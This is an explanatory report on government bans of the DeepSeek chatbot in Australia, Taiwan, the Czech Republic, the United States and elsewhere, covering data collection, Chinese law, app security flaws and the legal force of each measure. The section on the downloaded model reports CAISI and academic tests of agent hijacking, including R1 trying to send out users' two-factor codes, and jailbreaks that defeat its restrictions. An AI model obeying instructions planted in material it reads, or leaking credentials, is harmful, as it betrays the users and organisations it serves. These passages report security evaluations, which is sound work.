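# Bans on DeepSeek for government use: Australia, Taiwan, the United States and others

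## DeepSeek's services and the risks governments cited

Since January 2025, governments on several continents have barred their officials from using DeepSeek, a Chinese AI chatbot, on work devices and networks. Some did so by internal email, others by an order binding on many public bodies at once. US federal civilian agencies received no removal order until 2026, when the Department of Homeland Security told them to take DeepSeek technology off their systems and stop buying it, citing a risk to sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Orders DeepSeek Removal From Federal Civilian Agency Systems* (2026). These bans leave the public free to use DeepSeek, whereas Italy's block of January 2025 took the app away from ordinary users.

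DeepSeek, the company behind the chatbot of the same name, is based in Hangzhou in eastern China. Liang Wenfeng founded it in July 2023. He also founded its parent, High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using mathematical models. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a large language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. By 27 January DeepSeek was the top app in the United States, according to the Tennessee AI Advisory Council's *DeepSeek AI Security Assessment* (2025). The first bans on government use came within days.

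### Three routes to the model

What DeepSeek receives from an official depends on how the official reaches the model.

Most people use DeepSeek's hosted service through its app or website. The text they type is sent to DeepSeek's servers, where the model runs, along with their account details, IP address and a device identifier. In its privacy policy, last updated on 10 February 2026, DeepSeek (2026) states that it collects, processes and stores this data in China and uses what people type to train its models.

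Another company can also build DeepSeek into its own product through an API (application programming interface), a connection that sends text to DeepSeek's servers and returns answers. An official using that product may not know that it uses DeepSeek. DeepSeek's privacy policy does not cover such users and leaves the product's developer to tell them what happens to their data. The Tennessee council, which advises that state's government on AI, was particularly worried about this route. It advised the state to ask its vendors how they process state data and to prohibit DeepSeek-based models in vendor contracts.

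R1 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it on their own computers without sending any text to DeepSeek. A company such as Microsoft can also run the downloaded model on its servers. An official's text still leaves the government's computers in that case, but it goes to Microsoft rather than DeepSeek.

The Czech National Cyber and Information Security Agency (NÚKIB) made the fullest public case for a ban in its *Warning* (2025), issued on 9 July. It rated the threat from DeepSeek's app, website and API as high, which on its scale means likely to very likely, and exempted models that run locally with no connection to DeepSeek's servers. NÚKIB relied on its own analysis and on classified and unclassified material from unnamed domestic and foreign partners, so readers can check only some of its claims.

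### What DeepSeek collects and where it goes

NÚKIB concluded that the mobile app almost certainly collects everything a user gives the chatbot, along with data about the person and the device, and that all of it ends up on servers in China, where the authorities can access it. DeepSeek has disclosed the servers' location in every version of the policy discussed here.

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese-made DeepSeek AI model records extensive online user data* reported that DeepSeek's privacy policy of December 2024 listed "keystroke patterns or rhythms" among the data collected. The way a person types can help to identify them, whatever they are typing. The policy as updated on 14 February 2025 no longer included the clause, as NÚKIB noted, but it added location tracking, according to Hersey (2025) in *DeepSeek sees new EU data scrutiny amid confusion over new privacy terms*. The Tennessee council's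 assessment of March 2025 still listed keystroke patterns among the data sent to China. A privacy policy records only what a company declares, so the deletion does not show whether the app's behaviour changed.

NÚKIB also complained that DeepSeek does not specify how long it keeps data or whether it ever deletes them. This is a little unfair to the February policy, in which DeepSeek (2025) wrote that it keeps a user's input for as long as the account exists and destroys or anonymises data it no longer needs. But DeepSeek set no maximum period, and it allowed itself to keep data longer for a "legitimate business interest", which can cover many purposes.

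The evidence is less even on who else receives the data. NÚKIB named Huawei, China Mobile and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and said that its unpublished internal analysis confirmed this. A published test also supports the claim about ByteDance. NowSecure (2025), a US firm that sells mobile app security testing, observed the iPhone app sending device data to Volcengine, ByteDance's cloud platform. One of the addresses resolved to a machine in the United States registered to an American telecoms company, so a server's location can reveal little about who controls it. The public evidence for China Mobile is weaker. The Canadian security firm Feroot found code linked to the state-owned carrier in DeepSeek's web login, and a second group of experts confirmed the code for the Associated Press, but neither group observed any data transfer, as Fortune (2025) reported. NÚKIB's further claim that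 the app sends data to servers in Russia run by the Chinese company Taobao comes from a single unnamed partner.

In April 2025, South Korea's data protection authority announced that DeepSeek had transferred user information and prompts without permission while the app was available for download in the country. Global Times (2025), a Chinese state newspaper, reported the finding, citing Reuters, along with Beijing's response.

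Other chatbot companies collect similar data. Angela Zhang, a specialist in Chinese regulation at the University of Southern California, told NPR that data security concerns are "not unique to DeepSeek" and that European authorities had investigated OpenAI too (Newsmax, 2025). Ron Deibert, who directs the Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group on digital surveillance, made the same point about American platforms, according to The Citizen Lab's *China's DeepSeek AI is watching what you type* (2025). NowSecure also acknowledged that many apps gather data in similar ways. A government that bans DeepSeek but keeps ChatGPT therefore needs a reason other than data collection, and most have cited Chinese law.

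### The legal argument

The central provision is Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. In NÚKIB's paraphrase, it obliges every citizen and organisation to support and cooperate with national intelligence work and to keep secret what they learn of it. NÚKIB also cited three older laws. The National Security Law of 2015 imposes a general duty to assist the state in security matters. The Counter-Espionage Law of 2014 obliges Chinese companies to hand over information about foreign clients whom the authorities suspect of espionage, without independent judicial review. The Company Law of 2013 requires a Communist Party organisation inside companies.

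A separate problem comes from China's 2021 rules on software vulnerabilities, which require a technology manufacturer to report any security hole it discovers in its product to the industry ministry within two days and forbid it from disclosing the hole to foreign organisations. The ministry then passes the report to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. If DeepSeek found a hole in its app, Chinese intelligence could therefore know about it while foreign officials with the app on their phones did not.

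NÚKIB argued that DeepSeek must obey these laws, that its users' data is stored in China, and that Chinese state hackers already spy on the Czech Republic. A group known as APT31, which NÚKIB ties to the Ministry of State Security, had been attacking an unclassified network of the Czech foreign ministry since 2022. NÚKIB concluded that China is "highly likely" to use DeepSeek's products for intelligence. The premises have decent support, but the conclusion is a forecast. NÚKIB cited no case in which a Chinese agency had obtained a DeepSeek user's data, though the classified material may contain one.

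NÚKIB tried to strengthen the forecast with facts about the company, but they are weak evidence. Liang attended a symposium hosted by the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, which is evidence of standing more than of control. High-Flyer held the official status of a national high-tech enterprise. Liang was "probably" involved in research with possible military uses, through a university professor who holds patents on driving autonomous vehicles across battlefields. The legal argument does not depend on these facts, because it would apply equally to any Chinese company that runs an AI service from servers in China.

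American companies also receive orders from their government. In *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, Matt Pearl and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argue that the difference is that Chinese agencies can reach user data without the legal process that a rule-of-law country would require. The case against DeepSeek seems to depend mainly on this difference, so people who doubt that legal process does much to restrain Western intelligence services will find it weaker.

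After South Korean ministries blocked DeepSeek, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said on 6 February 2025 that China had never required, and never would require, companies or individuals to collect or store data illegally, as reported in Global Times' *China has never demanded enterprises collect data illegally* (2025). Guo repeated this in April and accused other countries of overstretching the idea of national security. His reply does not address NÚKIB's concern that Chinese law compels companies to cooperate, which makes that cooperation legal. DeepSeek itself has said little. It did not answer the Associated Press about the China Mobile code, and it did not immediately respond to a reporter's question about the Czech warning, according to The Record's *DeepSeek a threat to national security, warns Czech cyber agency*.

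### Faults in the apps and an open database

Outsiders can examine the app's security themselves. NowSecure ran the iPhone app on real devices and published its findings on 6 February 2025, including the script it used to monitor the encryption routines.

NowSecure's main finding was that DeepSeek's iOS app sent registration and device data, such as the phone's language setting and operating system, without encryption. Apps normally encrypt what they send so that nobody else on the network can read or alter it. Apple enforces this through a feature called App Transport Security, which DeepSeek had switched off for the whole app. According to NowSecure's list of network addresses, the chat itself went over an encrypted connection. The firm's summary nonetheless lists prompts among the data at risk, which this flaw does not support.

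Where the app did encrypt, it did so badly in at least one place:

- It used 3DES, an old cipher that fell out of favour in 2016 after researchers showed that it could be broken, according to AppleInsider's *DeepSeek's iOS app sends unencrypted data to Chinese servers*.
- The programmers had hard-coded the key, meaning that they wrote it into the app itself, so anyone who takes the app apart can find the key and decrypt the data.
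- An initialisation vector is a fresh value that an encryption routine mixes in so that the same text does not come out the same way twice; the app used an empty one and kept reusing it, which leaves patterns for an attacker.

These are elementary mistakes, but the data NowSecure saw passing through this routine was a user ID generated by the app, not users' conversations. The firm also recovered a username and password from a cache on the phone, though an attacker could do this only under certain conditions, notably with physical access to the unlocked phone.

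For a government, the device data may matter more than the broken cipher. NowSecure gave the example of two people asking the same question about nanoparticles. One looks like a student, while the other is using a new iPad connected through FirstNet, the American network for emergency services, and is clearly worth a spy's attention. The phone's name, which is often the owner's name by default, makes it even easier to tell such users apart.

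NÚKIB lists almost the same faults in the iPhone app and says partners' analysis confirmed them. Its list for Android is longer. For instance, the app does not properly check the certificates that prove a server's identity, and a weakness known as StrandHogg lets a malicious app show a fake login screen in its place. NÚKIB attributes one Android finding, poor detection of phones whose built-in restrictions have been removed, to its internal analysis. It published no test data for any of these findings.

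In late January 2025, researchers at Wiz, a cloud-security company, searched for DeepSeek's systems on the public internet and within minutes found a database that required no password. One table held more than a million log entries dating back to 6 January, including chat histories and secret keys in plain text. Anyone who found the database could have taken full control of it. Wiz looked no further than it needed to and told DeepSeek, which promptly secured it. The Tennessee council suggested that intruders might have got in earlier and kept their access, but offered no evidence of this.

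Wiz drew a lesson about young AI companies in general from the leak, which had nothing to do with the Chinese state. The leak shows that officials' prompts were at risk from others besides Chinese intelligence. Both the leak and the app's faults were problems with the hosted service. NowSecure urged organisations to remove the app and suggested that they run the model themselves or use a version hosted by a company like Microsoft.

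### What stays in the downloaded model

Running the model locally avoids the data transfer behind most of the concerns discussed so far, but it does not change how the model behaves. The behavior governments mention most is censorship. NÚKIB cited DeepSeek's refusal to discuss the events in Tiananmen Square and its repetition of the Chinese Communist Party's position on Taiwan, though it placed this "beyond the justification" for its warning.

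At first it was unclear whether the censorship was built into the downloadable model. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (February 2025) reported that it seemed to be absent when the model ran locally. Later tests contradict this. In *R1dacted* (2025), Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues gathered questions on 96 categories of topic that Chinese censors watch. A language model wrote some of the questions, and most came from Reddit and Twitter. The researchers discarded every question that any of three American models flagged as harmful, put the rest to R1, and kept the roughly 10,030 that it would not answer properly. In 97 per cent of these, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and recited a stock passage praising China's position; in the others it refused to answer. These results show that the censorship is in the model's weights and covers many topics. They do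 not show how often an ordinary user would encounter it, because the researchers kept only the questions that R1 failed to answer properly.

According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), the official app adds filters on the server that interrupt or overwrite sensitive answers, which may be why early users thought the downloaded model was uncensored. People with a local copy can modify the model. Other groups have retrained R1 on factual answers to the suppressed questions, which reduced refusals while preserving its ability to reason. Naseh and colleagues bypassed the censorship in about 98 per cent of their samples with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat a model's restrictions.

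Security is harder to judge from the early reports. The Tennessee assessment cites only press articles and vendors' pages, and the council describes no tests of its own. The assessment gives R1's susceptibility to jailbreaks as 100 per cent in one place and 91 per cent in another, apparently because the figures came from different articles.

A better source is the evaluation published on 30 September 2025 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main office for testing AI models and part of the standards agency NIST. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Ticong (2025) reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran downloaded DeepSeek weights instead of using DeepSeek's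 API. The results therefore apply directly to the kind of use that NÚKIB exempted.

The most worrying of them for a government office concerns agent hijacking. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools, such as reading and sending email. In a hijacking attack, CAISI explains, someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent will read, for it to follow. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, followed such instructions 12 times as often on average as those built on the leading American models. In one test R1 tried to send out the user's two-factor login codes in 37 per cent of attempts, against 4 per cent for the American models. These tests took place in a simulated environment. Hijacking poses little risk to an official who only asks a local model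 to summarise a report, but anyone could attack an official who connects the model to a mailbox.

With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. This matters less for government use, since an official would have to make the malicious request. On censorship, CAISI counted four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives in DeepSeek's answers as in the American ones, though the rates were fairly low in absolute terms. In one set of questions, V3.1 went along with such narratives in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the American models.

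CAISI had a stake in the results. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". The 2025 results also cover older models. CAISI found then that DeepSeek cost more to use than a comparable American model, but when CAISI (2026) tested the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. The second evaluation reported capability and cost but no results on hijacking, jailbreaks or censorship, so the 2025 security figures may not apply to V4.

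Not all Chinese models share the weakness. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of the publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from a Beijing company. However, attacks tailored to the model still worked better on it than on the closed American models.

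## Government-wide orders in Australia, Taiwan and the Czech Republic

Australia, Taiwan and the Czech Republic each used existing rules on risky technology to act against DeepSeek across much of their public sector. Taiwan acted first, on 31 January 2025, followed by Australia on 4 February and the Czech Republic in July. The measures differ considerably in legal force. For example, the Czech government ordered ministries to stop using DeepSeek through a resolution separate from the warning issued by NÚKIB, the country's cybersecurity agency, which is not itself a ban.

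### Australia's federal direction

The Australian government sets security rules for its own departments in the Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF), a government policy rather than an Act of Parliament. It is binding because in November 2024 the home affairs minister, Tony Burke, directed the heads of "non-corporate Commonwealth entities", meaning most federal departments and agencies, to comply with it. His directive appears in the Department of Home Affairs' *Security of government business*. The secretary of Home Affairs, the department's most senior civil servant, can add to these rules at short notice. After considering advice from the government's technical agencies, the secretary may issue a direction that the head of each entity must follow, according to the department's *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF*.

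Stephanie Foster, the secretary, used this power late on 4 February 2025. In Direction 001-2025 she found that DeepSeek's products, applications and web services posed "an unacceptable level of security risk to the Australian Government", as quoted in Information Age's *DeepSeek ban extended to federal govt devices*. She cited the amount of data DeepSeek collects and the risk that a foreign government could obtain it through "extrajudicial directions" that conflict with Australian law.

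Foster did not name China in that passage, and Burke called the government's approach "country-agnostic". Beijing called the ban a "politicisation" of trade and technology, according to HR Career's *DeepSeek sees government bans*. Anton van den Hengel, who directs an AI research centre at the University of Adelaide, also thought the app's origin explained the ban, rather than anything the app did. His view is closer to Burke's than it sounds, because Foster's test applies to any country but its result depends on which government can give the company orders. A chatbot with identical data collection could pass if it ran from somewhere else. Van den Hengel added that anyone can inspect DeepSeek's open model, so people would already have found any unethical code in it. That argument applies at most to the downloadable model, and the faults NowSecure published two days after the direction were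 in the app.

The direction binds bodies such as the Australian Electoral Commission and the Bureau of Meteorology, along with politicians and their staff. It does not bind the public broadcaster ABC, Australia Post or NBN Co, the state-owned broadband company. The government expects such corporate bodies to treat the PSPF as better practice, according to Mallesons' *The Protective Security Policy Framework has been updated*. The law firm notes that private contractors must follow PSPF rules where their contracts require it. A consultancy working for a federal department may therefore have a stricter duty than Australia Post.

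Agencies had to prevent the "access, use or installation" of DeepSeek on government systems and devices and to remove any copies they found. Officials may still use it on personal devices that are not connected to government networks.

An agency can seek an exemption only if it needs DeepSeek for national security or regulatory functions, including compliance and law enforcement. InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices* notes that this is narrower than Australia's 2023 direction on TikTok, which lets an agency's chief security officer approve any "legitimate business reason". Exemptions for DeepSeek are also temporary, according to Startup Daily's *Chinese gen AI app DeepSeek has been banned from Australian government devices* (2025).

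Home Affairs relies largely on agencies' own reports to check compliance. Agencies had to report back "as soon as possible", according to VOV World's *Australia bans DeepSeek on government devices citing security concerns*. They also assess their own compliance with the whole PSPF every year. According to IDM's *Legacy IT Still Blocking Government Cyber Uplift*, an official report acknowledged the "optimism bias" of such self-assessments, and the government planned a pilot to verify them.

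### The Deny List of October 2025

On 22 October 2025 Foster issued Direction 004-2025, which requires agencies to follow a new Commonwealth Technology Standard. The standard includes a Deny List of banned products. Agencies had until 31 October to remove everything on the list and must also remove any products added later, according to Cyber Daily's *Home Affairs updates Protective Security Policy Framework* (2025).

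iTnews' *Home Affairs streamlines risk vetting for gov tech suppliers* reports that the only entries the department had made public were TikTok, DeepSeek and the Russian security company Kaspersky. Separate PSPF directions already covered all three, so for DeepSeek the new direction mostly repeated an existing duty. It does not seem to have replaced the earlier one, since the Department of Home Affairs still lists Direction 001-2025 beside 004-2025 on a page that runs to February 2026, and Global Trade Alert's *Federal government prohibits DeepSeek on government devices* records no revocation date.

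The main change is that Home Affairs can now ban another product by adding a line to a list. The exemption may also have loosened slightly. Cyber Daily describes exemptions from the Deny List for "legitimate business reasons", the phrase from the TikTok direction, and gives regulatory, national security and law enforcement work only as examples. But an agency that wants to use DeepSeek presumably still has to meet the narrower test in the February direction while that direction stands.

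By 2 February 2026, agencies also had to adopt a policy on sharing their risk assessments through Home Affairs, set up a process for authorising applications, and report these changes to the department. The gap in the rules on personal devices may also be closing, since the Department of Home Affairs' *PSPF Release 2026 now available* (2026) lists new obligations for staff who use their own devices for work.

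### How the Australian states copied the direction

The direction does not bind state governments, which have to apply the PSPF only when they handle federal classified material. Each state that wanted a ban therefore needed its own order. The New South Wales Department of Customer Service had already blocked DeepSeek for its staff on 30 January, before the federal direction, saying that it treated many new applications this way, according to iTnews' *Most Australian states and territories ban DeepSeek*.

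South Australia acted the morning after the federal direction. In a ruling under the state's cyber security framework, the South Australian Government (2025) told agencies to remove DeepSeek, block it by technical means and instruct staff not to use it for any government work or enter government information into it. The ruling does not ban DeepSeek from personal devices, but an official who pasted a draft briefing into it on a private phone would still break the staff instruction, which no network filter could enforce. Agencies that let staff access official data from their own devices must also formally assess the risk of having DeepSeek on them.

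Western Australia was stricter about proof of compliance. The WA Government's *Restrictions on the use of DeepSeek Products, Applications and Web Services* (2025) required agencies to act "as soon as practicable" and to report their compliance to the state's cyber security unit by 19 February 2025, about two weeks after the federal direction. The ban did not cover other AI products.

Victoria chose a softer instrument, an administrative guideline. A public body that departs from it must give written reasons to the head of the state's Department of Premier and Cabinet, according to the Victorian Government's *Direction on the use of DeepSeek products, applications and web services*. The duties are also softer, because public bodies "must" prevent installation and remove existing copies, but the guideline only encourages them to adopt technical controls against use. Those controls matter because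 DeepSeek's website can be used in a browser without installing anything.

Victoria set unusually detailed conditions for exemptions. A body that needs DeepSeek for law enforcement or regulatory work must first complete a risk assessment and get approval from its head or a delegate. Staff may then use DeepSeek only on a separate device that has no access to official information and is kept away from sensitive conversations. They may sign in only with a generic email address or one that the chief security officer has approved, and may enter only public information. They must delete DeepSeek when they no longer need it. These conditions address the risks of the hosted service fairly well, since DeepSeek would learn little about who was asking, though the questions could still reveal what an investigator was interested in.

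Queensland first wrote a policy for DeepSeek alone. In April 2025 it replaced this with a general policy and a Restrictions List, six months before Home Affairs made a similar change. The Queensland Government's *Restricted applications, products and web services policy* (2025) allows an agency head to authorise any "legitimate business use" after a risk assessment, a wider exemption than the federal one. The state "strongly recommends", but does not require, that staff keep DeepSeek off personal devices they use for work.

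Queensland also suggested that agencies could enforce the ban by using device-management software to find and delete the app and internet filters to block the website. Neither method would reliably detect access through the API, so an agency would have to ask its vendors about that.

The Australian Capital Territory brought in its ban on 10 February, and the Northern Territory adopted its own policy. Tasmania was still considering its position when iTnews first asked. Morgan-Wicks (2025) then told state employees in *Banning DeepSeek* that the premier had issued a direction on 11 February, effective immediately, under the state's own version of the PSPF.

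South Australia and Victoria define DeepSeek's products in almost identical words, which suggests that both copied a common text, probably the federal direction. The definition covers everything that DeepSeek or an affiliated company supplies "directly or indirectly", which seems broad enough to include the API. It excludes an open-source language model if the agency runs it locally on a government system, the entire codebase is available for inspection and "appropriate mitigations" are in place. Neither state says what those mitigations are. Given CAISI's later findings on agent hijacking, one could be denying a local DeepSeek model access to mailboxes and other tools.

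### Taiwan's ban under the 2019 principles

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) also relied on existing rules, the Principles on Restricting the Use of Products That Endanger National Cyber Security, which the Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet, issued in 2019. They prohibit government agencies from using computer and communications products that might threaten national security (Chin, *Government agencies banned from using DeepSeek, digital ministry says*). On 31 January 2025 MODA classified DeepSeek as such a product, citing its Chinese origin, the transfer of data across borders and the risk of leaks.

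The English announcement is ambiguous about how binding this was. Its title is *DeepSeek Prohibited in Government Agencies to Prevent Cybersecurity Risk*, but in the first sentence the Ministry of Digital Affairs describes "a special warning advising" agencies to restrict DeepSeek. Further down, the ministry says that the 2019 rules "mandate" restrictions. Outsiders mostly read the announcement as binding. Chin reported a ban, and Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Digital Affairs adopted order blocking use of DeepSeek products* recorded an order. Premier Cho Jung-tai settled the question on 3 February by announcing that government departments were banned from using DeepSeek.

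Taiwan's measure covers a much wider range of organisations than Australia's federal direction, which does not bind the national postal service. The Taiwanese principles apply to central and local government, public schools and their teachers, state-owned enterprises, administrative corporations and public venues, including venues that contractors run for the state. They also cover critical infrastructure providers and government-funded foundations indirectly, by requiring the ministry or agency that oversees each industry to make sure that they comply.

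Before the DeepSeek ban, the Executive Yuan's guidelines already barred Taiwanese officials from giving any generative AI confidential government information, personal data or anything not authorised for release. For officials who follow these guidelines, the ban adds a restriction on harmless uses, such as summarising a public report. It also protects against officials who ignore the guidelines and against the collection of device data, which happens whatever the user types.

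MODA's announcement contains no exemption for research or local deployment. MODA's concern about data crossing borders would not apply to a model running on a ministry's own computers, but its objection to Chinese products might, so an agency would have reason to ask before running R1 locally.

The ministry also set no deadline, and Chin noted that it "did not elaborate on specifics or enforcement measures". Lin Chun-hsien, a legislator from the governing Democratic Progressive Party, urged agencies to quickly enforce a ban on high-risk Chinese technology, including DeepSeek and TikTok. This suggests that the 2019 principles had not always led to prompt action, though Lin gave no figures.

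### The Czech warning and the government resolution

The Czech Republic adopted two instruments with different effects, both dated 9 July 2025. NÚKIB issued its warning under section 12(1) of the Cyber Security Act, which requires the agency to issue one whenever it learns of a cyber threat. It based this warning on faults in DeepSeek's apps, the data they collect and the reach of Chinese law. The warning took legal effect on 10 July, when NÚKIB published it on its official notice board.

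The warning binds organisations that the Act regulates because they run critical information infrastructure, essential services or other important information systems. They must rate the threat from DeepSeek as "High" in their risk analysis, or give it a comparable rating if they use a different scoring method. They must then adopt "adequate security measures", according to NÚKIB's (2025) announcement.

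So NÚKIB set the risk rating and left each organisation to decide how to respond. An organisation could in principle keep using DeepSeek's website with safeguards, but it would have to justify this against a rating it cannot lower. Regulated organisations must also consider their security requirements when choosing a supplier and write them into the contract. The Act does not treat this as an unlawful restriction of competition, so a hospital or power company is legally protected if it refuses software that sends text to DeepSeek through the API, which NÚKIB expressly included.

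Phones are covered when they are part of a regulated system. NÚKIB was also concerned about other phones belonging to senior people in the organisations that run these systems, because an attacker could use information from the phones for blackmail. It could only recommend precautions for these phones. In its announcement, it advised people in high political or decision-making positions not to use DeepSeek at all, and asked the public to think about what they type into it.

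The government imposed the ban itself by a resolution instructing cabinet members, the ministries and other central authorities to ensure that the bodies under them do not use DeepSeek's products in their work. The ban covers the app, the website and the API on any state-owned device. Under the government's rules of procedure, the authorities had 30 days to comply, until about 8 August 2025. NÚKIB mentioned no duty to report compliance when it announced the resolution.

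Both instruments exempt DeepSeek's open models when an organisation runs them locally, the models cannot contact servers used by DeepSeek or its affiliates, and the full source code is public. The source code condition suits ordinary software better than language models, which consist mostly of trained parameters that nobody can read line by line to find out how a model will behave. On a very strict reading, DeepSeek's models might not qualify because the company does not publish their training data, but NÚKIB plainly meant the exemption to cover them.

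Whether the bans apply is less clear when a company such as Microsoft hosts the model, as NowSecure recommended. The service is then arguably Microsoft's product and not DeepSeek's, but the model is not running locally in the ordinary sense either. The South Australian and Victorian rules raise the same difficulty, since they exempt only models on "a government system".

The warning also exempts security testing, research and analysis of DeepSeek's products. In its summary of the resolution, NÚKIB mentions only the exemption for local models, so a researcher at a state body who wanted to analyse the app on a state-owned phone would need to check the resolution itself.

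Charles University in Prague turned the warning into a ban for its staff. On 11 July, a day after NÚKIB's announcement, it prohibited them from using DeepSeek for business purposes on work devices or on personal devices connected to the university's network. In the university's *Warning relating to the use of certain “DeepSeek” products* (2025), the head of its cybersecurity department presented the ban as a response to the "high-level threat". The university repeated both of NÚKIB's exemptions almost word for word, so its computer scientists can still test the app and run R1 on their own machines. Its ban covers more types of device than the cabinet's resolution, which applies only to those the state owns.

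### Other national measures

NÚKIB also listed the countries and territories that had acted against DeepSeek by 4 April 2025: Australia, Taiwan, Canada, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Italy, South Korea, India and some US states. It did not say which body acted in each country or under what power, so the list does not show that Canada, the Netherlands, Denmark or Norway issued government-wide orders. The list also covers different kinds of measure, including, as NÚKIB noted, Italy's and South Korea's removal of DeepSeek from app stores used by the general public.

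NÚKIB argued that such a varied group of countries must be responding to an "objective identification and evaluation of the risk", but the number of bans is weaker evidence than this suggests. The Australian states largely adopted the federal government's finding, and NÚKIB cited other governments' measures among the reasons for its own threat rating. If governments rely on each other in this way, there may be far fewer independent investigations than bans.

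## Notices by single ministries and agencies: South Korea, India and US federal bodies

NÚKIB lists South Korea and India among the countries that had acted against DeepSeek, but the limits on officials' use that the press reported in those two countries came from individual ministries. US federal bodies also acted separately for most of 2025.

The office that runs an institution's computers can usually decide what staff may install or open on them. It can therefore block DeepSeek within hours by emailing staff and updating a web filter, without a new law or published finding. The notice applies only to that institution's staff, and the office can withdraw it just as quickly.

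Few of these offices published their notices, so most are known from leaked copies or from what a spokesperson told a reporter. Headlines tended to name a larger body than the one responsible, such as "Congress" for one chamber's administrative office. In the US Navy's case, the mistake was still being repeated more than a year later.

### The US Navy email

On Friday 24 January 2025, four days after DeepSeek released R1, some US Navy personnel received an email addressed to "shipmates". The sender told them not to download, install or use the model "in any capacity", at work or privately, because of "potential security and ethical concerns associated with the model's origin and usage". CNBC first reported the email the following Tuesday in *U.S. Navy bans use of DeepSeek due to ‘security and ethical concerns’* (2025). A Navy spokesperson confirmed to CNBC that the email was genuine and said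 it referred to an existing policy on generative AI.

A day later the Navy said people had misread the email. Commander Tim Hawkins, a Navy spokesman, told Stars and Stripes, a newspaper for the US military, that the email was a reminder of a standing rule against "publicly accessible, open-source AI programs or systems". The sender had mentioned DeepSeek as the latest example. The rule dates from 2023 and also covers ChatGPT, which is not open source, so the Navy seems to have meant any AI tool open to the public. A Navy official also said the email went to fewer than 40 people before it spread more widely, according to TechSpot (2025), which credits Business Insider for the figure.

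The "Navy ban" was a reminder to a few dozen sailors, not a Navy-wide ban on DeepSeek. Sailors were already not supposed to use public chatbots for official work.

The Navy email cited the model's origin as a reason and covered personal use, whereas the spokespeople described a rule about official work, so the email seems to have gone further than the policy. Hawkins may also have overstated the policy. The passages that Stars and Stripes quotes from the September 2023 memo only advise against using AI in operations until the Navy has investigated and approved the security requirements.

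Not all accounts reflected the correction. In a letter of 10 February, Budd (2025) and three other senators referred to Navy guidance against open-source AI, not to a DeepSeek ban. But Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, reported that the Navy had issued a memo prohibiting service members from using DeepSeek. In March 2026, Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* (2026) still listed a Navy ban as a sign that the military does not want its staff using Chinese models. The email is poor evidence for that, because the Navy's rule applied equally to American chatbots.

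### The Pentagon's network block

The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, moved to block DeepSeek's website late on 28 January. By then Defense Department employees had been connecting to the chatbot from work computers for at least two days, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon workers used DeepSeek’s chatbot for days before block* (2025). Bloomberg relied on correspondence it had seen and on two anonymous sources, one of them a defence official. The agency did not respond to Bloomberg's questions.

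The block was patchy at first. On the Wednesday some staff saw a page reading "Website Blocked", while others could still open DeepSeek.

A web filter also does not affect copies of the model already on a machine. Military personnel had begun downloading an earlier DeepSeek release to their workstations in autumn 2024, and security teams did not object because they had not noticed the connection to China. After R1 became famous, some of the armed services began searching individual machines for code from Chinese chatbots to remove it.

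Meanwhile, Defense Department staff were using DeepSeek through Ask Sage, an authorised platform that does not connect them directly to Chinese servers. Nicolas Chaillan, who founded and runs the company, put the number of these users in the thousands, though he has a commercial interest in the figure. If he is right, the Pentagon blocked DeepSeek's website while many of its staff went on using the model. That is consistent if the concern is where users' text is sent, but it falls well short of a ban on DeepSeek.

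The services had no common policy underlying the filter. The Air Force had no guidance specific to DeepSeek, though it required approval before staff put certain sensitive information into commercial AI tools. The Army's guidance of June 2024 warned of privacy and security risks but discouraged commanders from banning generative AI outright.

Budd and the other senators asked the Pentagon's acting chief information officer how many employees had connected to Chinese servers, whether every device was free of the app, and whether sensitive information had leaked. They wanted answers by 4 March. Their letter cites Bloomberg for the incident, so it does not independently confirm it.

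### NASA, Commerce and other civilian agencies

NASA's measure was closer to what people thought the Navy had done. On 31 January, NASA's chief AI officer sent all personnel a memo barring the use of DeepSeek's products and services with "NASA's data and information or on government-issued devices and ...". The agency's security operations centre also blocked access to DeepSeek. NASA did not immediately comment, so the memo's text is known from the quotations in CNBC's *NASA becomes latest federal agency to block China’s DeepSeek* (2025).

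Under this wording, a NASA engineer can still use DeepSeek on a private phone at home, but not to summarise a NASA document. The AI officer's stated reason was that DeepSeek's servers are outside the United States. That reason does not apply to a downloaded model, but the phrase "products and services" seems broad enough to cover one on a NASA laptop.

Over several weeks in February and March, individual Commerce Department bureaus told staff that DeepSeek was banned on government devices. *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say* (Freifeld, 2025) bases this on a message seen by Reuters and on two people familiar with the matter. One mass email described access to DeepSeek as "broadly prohibited" on government-furnished equipment and told staff not to download, view or open any related app or website. The department did not immediately respond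 to Reuters, and the article did not identify the bureaus.

The word "broadly" suggests that the ban left room for exceptions. CAISI, whose tests of downloaded DeepSeek models were published that September, is part of NIST, a Commerce Department agency. Either CAISI had permission or the department did not consider testing model weights in a laboratory to be the kind of access it had prohibited.

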